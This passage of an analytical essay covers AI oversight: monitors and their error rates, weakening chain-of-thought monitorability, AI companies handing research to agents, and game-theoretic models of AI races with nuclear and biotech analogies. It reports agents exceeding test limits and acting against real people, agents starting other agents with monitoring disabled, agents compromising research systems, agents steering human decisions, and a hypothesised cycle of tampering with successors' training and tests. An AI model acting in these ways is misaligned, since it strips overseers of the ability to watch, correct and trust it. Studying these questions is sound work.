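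The last difference is that an AI agent with a goal and some ingenuity might look for ways around its rules, which a trading program doesn't do, though its owners may. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, reported that agents in one of its computer-security tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened the limits on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Although AISI had specialists and a narrow task, it found out that its limits were too loose only after the incident.

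### Using AI to watch AI

Someone or something therefore has to watch what happens inside the limits. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control" from the study of organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise properly. They think it is crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without tiring or missing too much. An expert may not be able to oversee even one agent that works faster than people can read.

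AI companies deal with this by having one AI monitor another. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 109 alarms a day, nine of them real. A person can look into 109 alarms but not 10,000 actions, so the monitor makes human oversight possible again. But the person has to keep taking the alarms seriously for months, even though only about one in twelve is real.

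A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors that each independently miss one harmful action in ten would together miss one in a hundred. If both run on the same model, they may overlook the same things, and the second then adds little. The doctors who reached the machine's wrong diagnosis unaided added little as a check for the same reason.

Alfonseca and colleagues emphasise that no AI can guarantee that another AI poses no catastrophic risk. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions falls far short of that guarantee, but it is still very useful if people can survive the 1% it misses. It is much less useful if a single miss could be fatal.

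People can keep control of an AI system without reading everything it does if a monitor watches it and they can check the monitor. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. A company can test its monitors the same way by planting harmful actions among the ordinary ones. This only measures how well a monitor catches the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant.

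Monitors have relied heavily on reading an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this text has been informative. A transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning before it produces the next piece of text, so it has had to write down intermediate results and build on them, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers. Monitors could follow the reasoning by reading those results.

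At first, this worked fairly well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and monitors that saw only actions and final answers did far worse. In a May 2026 report, which it introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI judged that existing oversight largely worked for the systems of the time but could degrade in more than twenty ways.

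Seven months later, some of this was happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. A more capable model needs to write out less of its reasoning, which leaves less for people to check. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

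This is strong evidence that oversight is getting harder, because the institute tests models before their release and had set out its expectations in advance. It doesn't show that monitors have stopped working. Taylor and colleagues say the earlier forecast described what was likely to happen without effective intervention, so they think people could slow or prevent the decline. For instance, a developer could test each new model for monitorability and delay any that was much harder to monitor than the last. But the developer would lose time, and a rival might not wait.

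Verma (2026) warns against relying on containment instead in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. After agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, AI companies quickly restricted their systems, but their ability to detect a loss of control did not improve as fast. The bank's £500 limit would still hold if nobody could follow the agent's reasoning, but the bank would be slower to discover a kind of harm it had never set a limit on.

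## How much AI companies have handed over to their own AI

AI companies' agents write the code that trains the next model, help to test that model, and monitor one another. A fault that the staff miss this year could therefore turn up next year in a more capable system. By contrast, a bank that discovers its AI agent has caused a new kind of harm can add another limit and carry on, because the agent has no part in building its replacement.

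*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses "handoff" to mean a company transferring its own research to AI agents. The paper divides that research into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to study and what to release. Handoff is complete when agents have the ability and authority to do all three without human involvement.

They fear what they call a misalignment cycle. An agent with aims its makers never intended could tamper with its successor's training so that the successor shared those aims, and then tamper with the tests so that nobody noticed. The successor could do the same, with greater abilities. They don't claim this has happened. But standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had trained to be misaligned, so testing alone might not prevent it.

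AI companies are under the strongest pressure to delegate decisions to AI. Anthropic reports that its model Claude spends about 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. Without the waiting, a session would take a fifth as long, and by Amdahl's law, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the time as the AI gets faster. The companies also expect that an early lead in using AI to build AI could become permanent. If competition pushes people out of decision-making, it should happen at these companies first.

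The handoff report comes from Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced a team to build safety products, starting with software for monitoring AI agents, so it stands to gain if people worry about how well AI is monitored. But most of the report's figures come from the AI companies' own publications, and those companies have little reason to exaggerate how rarely their staff check what the AI does.

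### Work

Agents now do most of the hands-on work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code it was adding to its shared codebase. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar result, measured in hours. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day a person worked, and by November for 5.7.

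These numbers measure activity. People can make every decision on a project even when AI does all the hands-on work, and an agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea still adds to the total. OpenAI itself warns that the amount of code is easy to count but has an uncertain relationship to research progress.

A better measure is a six-step scale, published by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Two of the steps matter most here:

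- "AI collaborates" means that agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the choices and put the pieces together.
- "AI leads" means that agents do most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

Anthropic rates more than 90% of its research and development as "AI collaborates" or above. The share that AI leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. So AI still worked under close direction in nearly two-thirds of the work, and Anthropic found no part that Claude did fully autonomously.

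The rise in AI-led work shows that people are making fewer of the small decisions along the way. A researcher who asks an agent for a faster way to filter training data, and approves what comes back, may never learn which other methods the agent rejected. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues go further and take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing off important decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. Their own definition doesn't support this, because people still approve the results of work that AI leads.

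The average also doesn't show how the work is spread. AI might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects. In the second case, AI would already be running whole lines of research, with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report each kind of task separately and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every step.

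In mid-2026, agents at OpenAI still needed a lot of help. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

### Review

Anthropic uses AI monitors to search transcripts of its agents' actions for signs of harm. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which means the agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million a week. Other AI systems then filter and summarise the flags before any reach a person.

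| Stage | Transcripts a week |
|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50–100 million |
| AI monitors flag | About 100,000 |
| Staff read | About 50 |

Staff therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two Anthropic documents and covers only the company's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 post that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions were sent for review.

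These shares are a poor measure of control. In 2026, around 10,000 OpenAI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. They produced about 130 billion tokens, which one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through. Nobody had to read it all, because a computer could check the proof.

Most research code has no such check, but even there, reading more would help little. Suppose 100 of a week's 50 million transcripts contain something harmful. If staff read 50 at random, they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any of them. If they read 5,000, the chance is still only about 1 in 100.

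Now suppose the monitors flag 90 of the 100 harmful cases, the filters pass 45 to staff, and staff recognise 40. The company catches 40% of the harmful cases while still reading only 50 transcripts. It could catch more by improving the filters, which discard half of the harmful cases the monitors flag, than by hiring people to read transcripts at random.

The important figure is how much harm gets past every stage, and no company has published it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring it by planting flaws, as airports do with images of fake weapons. American medical laboratories must similarly analyse samples whose known results are withheld from them. Apollo Research has tried this kind of test on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who read what the monitors send them. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations"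 of its human review.

Staff also have to act in time. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The monitoring worked well, but the agent could have done more damage in that time.

A sudden wave of flags would lengthen the delay. At the current rate of 50 a week, staff would need almost two years to read 5,000. They would surely read faster in an emergency, but the companies haven't shown how much faster.

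The gaps in monitoring are more worrying than the tiny share of transcripts that people read, because a monitor can't flag a transcript it never receives, however many people review its flags. Agents at OpenAI have started other agents with monitoring turned off, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

### Decisions

People still make most of the decisions. They set the general direction of research, and senior staff or safety committees approve the major steps, such as releasing a model. OpenAI's staff used this authority in July 2026 to temporarily shut down a service the company used for training, after they found that agents had compromised its research systems.

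AI companies are handing the choice of experiments to AI sooner than the approval of major steps. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. That person was much like a bank manager who sets the rules for payments but doesn't watch individual ones. Such a person can have real control only if they can judge whether the research is heading toward useful results.

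An approval can also become a formality. In an Anthropic study that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave people AI agents secretly assigned to favour a particular option. People chose that option 86% of the time. How bad this is depends on how many would have chosen it anyway, but it suggests that an agent can steer a decision that formally belongs to someone else.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies plant bad proposals and count how often staff reject them. They also want each company to list the decisions it will never leave to AI. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether an AI agent has made a decision the company meant to keep for people.

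Another useful figure would be how much computing power agents can use without human approval. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks a company staffed by the world's most brilliant people would probably make less progress than is made today if it had only a hundredth of today's computing power. If he is right, a cap would restrict agents even when nobody understood their ideas, much as the bank's daily limit restricts payments nobody has checked.

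### Whether AI research has sped up

With agents doing so much of the work, research should be going faster unless something else is holding it back. The most detailed outside check on whether AI research and development (R&D) has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit, had the equivalent of about two and a half people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, and METR took no payment.

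METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than open-ended research.

The published part of the evidence relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

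In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The newer internal models, whose scores outsiders normally never see, make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But one of the researchers METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

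The staff's estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

The two figures could still both be right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress depends on better methods as well as more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

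speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experimental compute)

Without extra computing power for experiments, labour has to speed up four to nine times, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to around ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

That is close to the staff's 12, but it depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If labour mattered three times as much as computing power, a speed-up of only about 2.5 to 4.3 would be enough, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. So the agreement only weakly supports the polls.

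AI can speed up research without reducing human control. Globaia, summarizing METR's findings, attributes the speedup mainly to AI that assists researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen early signs of such contributions.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's own research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company used AI to write most of its production code, but its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more investment in its organisation.

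Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much less cautious a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs by itself and said people would keep overseeing it.

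The interview and the October findings may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug new models, which is much less than AI that builds its successor alone. Three of the four models came out after Argon, and more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement. But Kavukcuoglu credited AI with better models as well as faster releases. A new reading of the company's index would be better evidence than a press interview or the number of launches.

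It also doesn't follow that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as Google DeepMind, because each company's rate is relative to its own past. If Anthropic improved by 8 points a year during a slow period and now improves by 16, its pace has doubled, but compared with a normal pace of 10, the same 16 points is a 60% increase. METR acknowledges that progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. The companies use different indexes too, and METR had no similar role in Google DeepMind's finding.

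Even the Anthropic figure is hard to check because of redactions. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. That concern is reasonable, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR's team wasn't unanimous.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why outside access still matters. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version the company thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

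In a securities filing on 2 November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating progress. The threshold is twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and the company meets it by either observing or expecting that rate. Cotra reads METR's assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

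### The forecast for 2027 or 2028

Pistillo and colleagues write that handoff will soon be complete and that frontier AI companies expect this between 2027 and 2028. Neither of the two sources they cite is a company's forecast of complete handoff.

In its post on research acceleration, OpenAI says it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That researcher would work "under human supervision", so this would not be a complete handoff. The company also says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it might not be right to pursue it quickly.

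The other source is a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who doesn't speak for the whole company there. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Clark and Marina Favaro call recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", but they think it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Google DeepMind's chief promises to keep people involved, so the prediction that soon nobody will be involved is Apollo Research's own.

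Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that AI will keep taking over research at about its recent pace. But the published shares, under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, are consistent with very different future trends.

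If we treat the first figure as 1% and the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If the share follows that S-shaped curve, the same two figures put it at about 92% by February 2027. The share could also stall at 40% if the remaining tasks are much harder to automate.

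AI that speeds up research could help produce better AI, which would speed up research further. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of this feedback loop leads to superintelligence within a year. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may matter more as other obstacles disappear. METR analyzed bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how much room for further acceleration METR found.

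Even if AI led all of Anthropic's research by February 2028, handoff would be incomplete by Apollo Research's definition, because "AI leads" still means people supervise and approve the work. To remove people entirely, the company would also have to authorize an agent to start a large training run or release a model. Someone would have to approve that change, and they would be much more likely to do so if they believed a rival had already made it.

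## Whether rivals can agree to hold back

Fear of a rival can make every developer less careful, even if all of them dread a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Capability (c) is how fast a team could build the AI without precautions. It depends on things like talent and money, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and a maximum, µ.
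- Safety (s) is how careful a team chooses to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones.
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, because precautions slow a team down.
- The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e.

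Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both take complete precautions, A wins safely, which is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. But B can overtake A by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, and a nearly 70% chance of winning safely itself is worth more to B than 0.5. So A cuts its safety too, B cuts further, and so on.

The teams stop cutting safety when A's reaches 0.6. B could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and winning that way would be worth at most 0.3 to it. Letting A win is also worth 0.3 to B, because it gives B a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. A therefore wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. A's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.6 and B's from 0.5 to 0.3, so both would have gained from an agreement to stay careful. If the teams hated losing as much as a disaster (e = 1), A's safety would fall to 0.3 and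 the chance of disaster would be 70%.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these average chances of disaster when enmity is 1. A higher µ means that skill matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

| Teams | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
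| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The model assumes that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster, so these results are more useful as comparisons than as forecasts. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by being reckless. But extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

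More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. With µ at 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability both settle on a safety of 0.5. If one team cut its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by one point, but a win at that level of safety is worth only half as much as a certain success, so the gain is half a point. The cut would also add a point of risk in the half of cases where the team was going to win anyway, which cancels the gain. Teams that know everyone's capability cut their precautions much further when the race is close, and the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

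### When an unsafe win hurts everyone

In this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy. Many people who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma make a similar assumption. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, both end up worse off than if neither had.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this result by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that definition, a country that pauses alone must lose security. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so it could never show that racing was a mistake. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is immediate, while the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future. Governments may think this way, but they could change their minds.

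Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, include a cost that both countries pay if either one rushes. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances, but a careful country has only a 20% chance of beating one that rushes. One country's expected payoffs are then:

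| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It rushes, its rival is careful | 74 | 44 |
| Both rush | 50 | 20 |
| It is careful, its rival rushes | 26 | −4 |

With the smaller cost, rushing is always better, so both countries rush and get 50 when they could have had 60. With the larger cost, a country whose rival is careful does better to be careful too. It would still rush if it expected its rival to, so there are two stable outcomes, and both countries prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. The change happens when:

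shared cost > (0.5 − careful country's chance against a rusher) × (value of first place − value of second place)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 80, or 24. "Careful" still means building AGI, but without cutting corners. The model also assumes that one of the two countries will succeed, so it supports an agreement on safety more directly than it supports a ban.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to a ban. If the rival isn't building superintelligence, a country should build it only if the chance of winning safely times the value of winning exceeds the chance of doom times the harm doom would do. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. One reader objected that winning could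 be worth far more to leaders who hope AI will save them from dying of old age. The author replied that heads of AI companies might think like that, but most government decision-makers don't.

### Leaders and laggards

Real rivals are rarely evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country can start ahead, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. One co-author, Aguirre, has a plan that would stop companies from building the AI systems that the countries are racing to build. The paper's formulas can be applied to a race in which the winner takes everything and small leads matter a lot.

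If the countries are evenly matched, each prefers to pause when the other does, as long as a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other kept racing. If one country is ahead and would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses and the laggard races when a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard races because the leader's pause is its only real chance to catch up.

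If the leader pauses, its rivals may therefore not follow. Sharing the benefits helps. If the loser of a safe race still got 30% of what the winner got, the laggard would join the pause at 2.2 instead of 3.6. These outcomes depend on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, and two governments may disagree widely about that.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also finds a middle range of risk where either outcome is stable, but puts it much higher. If players in that game can choose only to be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety becomes stable when unsafe development carries a 51.5% risk of disaster, and mutual recklessness stays stable up to 92.1%. The difference from the LessWrong post's 10% arises largely because players who suffer a disaster in the experiment lose only their winnings, while in the post they lose far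 more than they could have won.

Companies might hold back even if they cared only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, they always race. When it is high, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. At levels in between, either racing or holding back can last.

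Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of the firms' top speed instead of half, and the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety, the lowest risk at which restraint is possible falls to a fifth of its previous level. This gives firms that want to slow down together a reason to pay for safety research, even if it helps their competitors.

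### What verification adds

In a stag hunt, two countries may both want to be careful and still race because neither trusts the other. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 40, a country should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to be careful too. The required confidence is 24 divided by the shared cost, so it falls to 24% when the cost is 100. Inspections can therefore be less reliable when a race would be worse, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*.

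In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would rather cheat even if it knows its rival is honest, so inspections help only if cheating brings a penalty, such as sanctions or a return to racing. Abraham and colleagues show why the threat of a return to racing may be weak for AGI, since the game ends when someone builds it. If there is a 10% chance of that each year, countries can expect nine more years of ordinary benefits from cooperating. If the chance is 50%, they can expect only one, so the threat of losing those benefits deters cheating much less.

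Hidden progress makes cheating more tempting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a company's internal work stays secret for six months and safety research moves at half of top speed, a company that cheats can build a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, companies can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before cheating is noticed is short enough. Placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten it.

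This is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous. The teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and can't respond to cheating, so learning about a rival's capability only tells them how close the race is. The firms in the 2026 model can watch each other and react. Rivals who want an agreement should therefore focus on showing what they are doing, and they don't have to reveal everything they are able to do.

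An inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying with an arms control agreement may also show its enemy where to attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, think this is the main reason that arms control is so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control works best when inspectors can easily distinguish military from civilian uses, and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and armed forces.

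### Nuclear weapons

The first nuclear race shows how a lack of information can keep a country racing after its rival has stopped. Scientists in the United States feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, but the newsletter Thoughts in Between points out that Germany had given up its programme as early as 1942. The Americans worked this out only in late 1944. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the project, but nearly everyone else carried on.

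In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine do today. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

This restraint required sacrifices from some countries. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, though it had never fully controlled them, in return for promises about its borders that Russia later broke. Restraint has mostly held for more than half a century, partly because bomb fuel is hard to make and inspectors can measure how much of it a country has. The United States also helped by promising to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and by pressing South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret nuclear weapons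 work. But inspectors missed much of Iraq's programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Kennedy's fear that nuclear weapons would spread widely did not come true, which is the best evidence against the claim that every country will build a decisive weapon once it can. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries that had no bomb, while the leading nuclear powers kept theirs. Under an agreement to slow frontier AI, the leading countries would themselves have to hold back.

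The United States offered something like this in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have taken control of dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to stop first and trust the Americans to follow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports the lesson that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. It also notes that a disruptive technology can briefly make leaders take radical ideas seriously.

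A better example of restraint between leaders is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles. Each could check by satellite that the other was complying. Each side gave up only a moderate amount, because nobody was sure such defences would work. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build the defences the treaty had banned.

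### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and in 1972 countries began signing a treaty that banned such weapons. The United States gave up little, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. As far as anyone knows, the United States has kept its promise for more than fifty years.

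The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited it.

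The treaty had no inspectors. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the civilian organisation who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. This is what happens in a stag hunt without trust. The Soviet case also counts against Katzke and Futerman's view that a treaty on superintelligence would hardly need enforcement if both sides were rational and understood the danger. Soviet leaders understood the danger of plague and smallpox well, and they still broke the treaty.

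Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that visits would expose the secrets of its biodefence work and its drug companies without reliably catching cheats. The same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors would have needed extensive access and still learned very little.

### Cloning and gene editing

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Nearly thirty years later, there has been no credible report of a cloned person. Many countries ban human cloning, and most people find the idea repellent. Countries have also given up little by holding back, because few people want a cloned child and the method fails far too often to try on humans. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2017 placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. This supports Barnett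 and colleagues' claim that cloning offers no quick advantage to a country that defects.

Changing the genes that people pass on to their children is easier and more tempting. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No clinic has openly offered the procedure since.

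This restraint has also required little sacrifice so far, because most parents who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. It depends on laws, medical licences and the fear of professional disgrace, and it is starting to come under financial pressure. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

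He Jiankui broke the rule against creating gene-edited babies, but the rule survived because the three children gave neither him nor China any power over anyone else. If a company secretly built a superintelligence, sending those responsible to prison afterwards might not return things to how they were.

### The collections of restrained technologies

Military rivals and fertility clinics are only part of the record. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people gave up something valuable because of harm it might do to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

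| Technology | Estimated value given up | Restraint since | What sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering the climate | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 | Local protests that grew into national movements, and accidents |
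| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone | 1974 | Ethics boards answer for harm in a trial more than for deaths from delay |

If these estimates are roughly right, people have given up enormous gains without any treaty. The estimates also show that restraint can kill people, and anyone who wants to slow medical AI should take that seriously.

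But the people who said no were rarely the ones who would have profited. An ethics board doesn't profit from approving a vaccine trial, whereas an AI company that slows down loses sales. None of the three would have let one country dominate another, either. The list does include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and human genetic engineering, but only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) says the project also covers people who merely showed hesitation or caution, so the project can't show how often people refuse outright.

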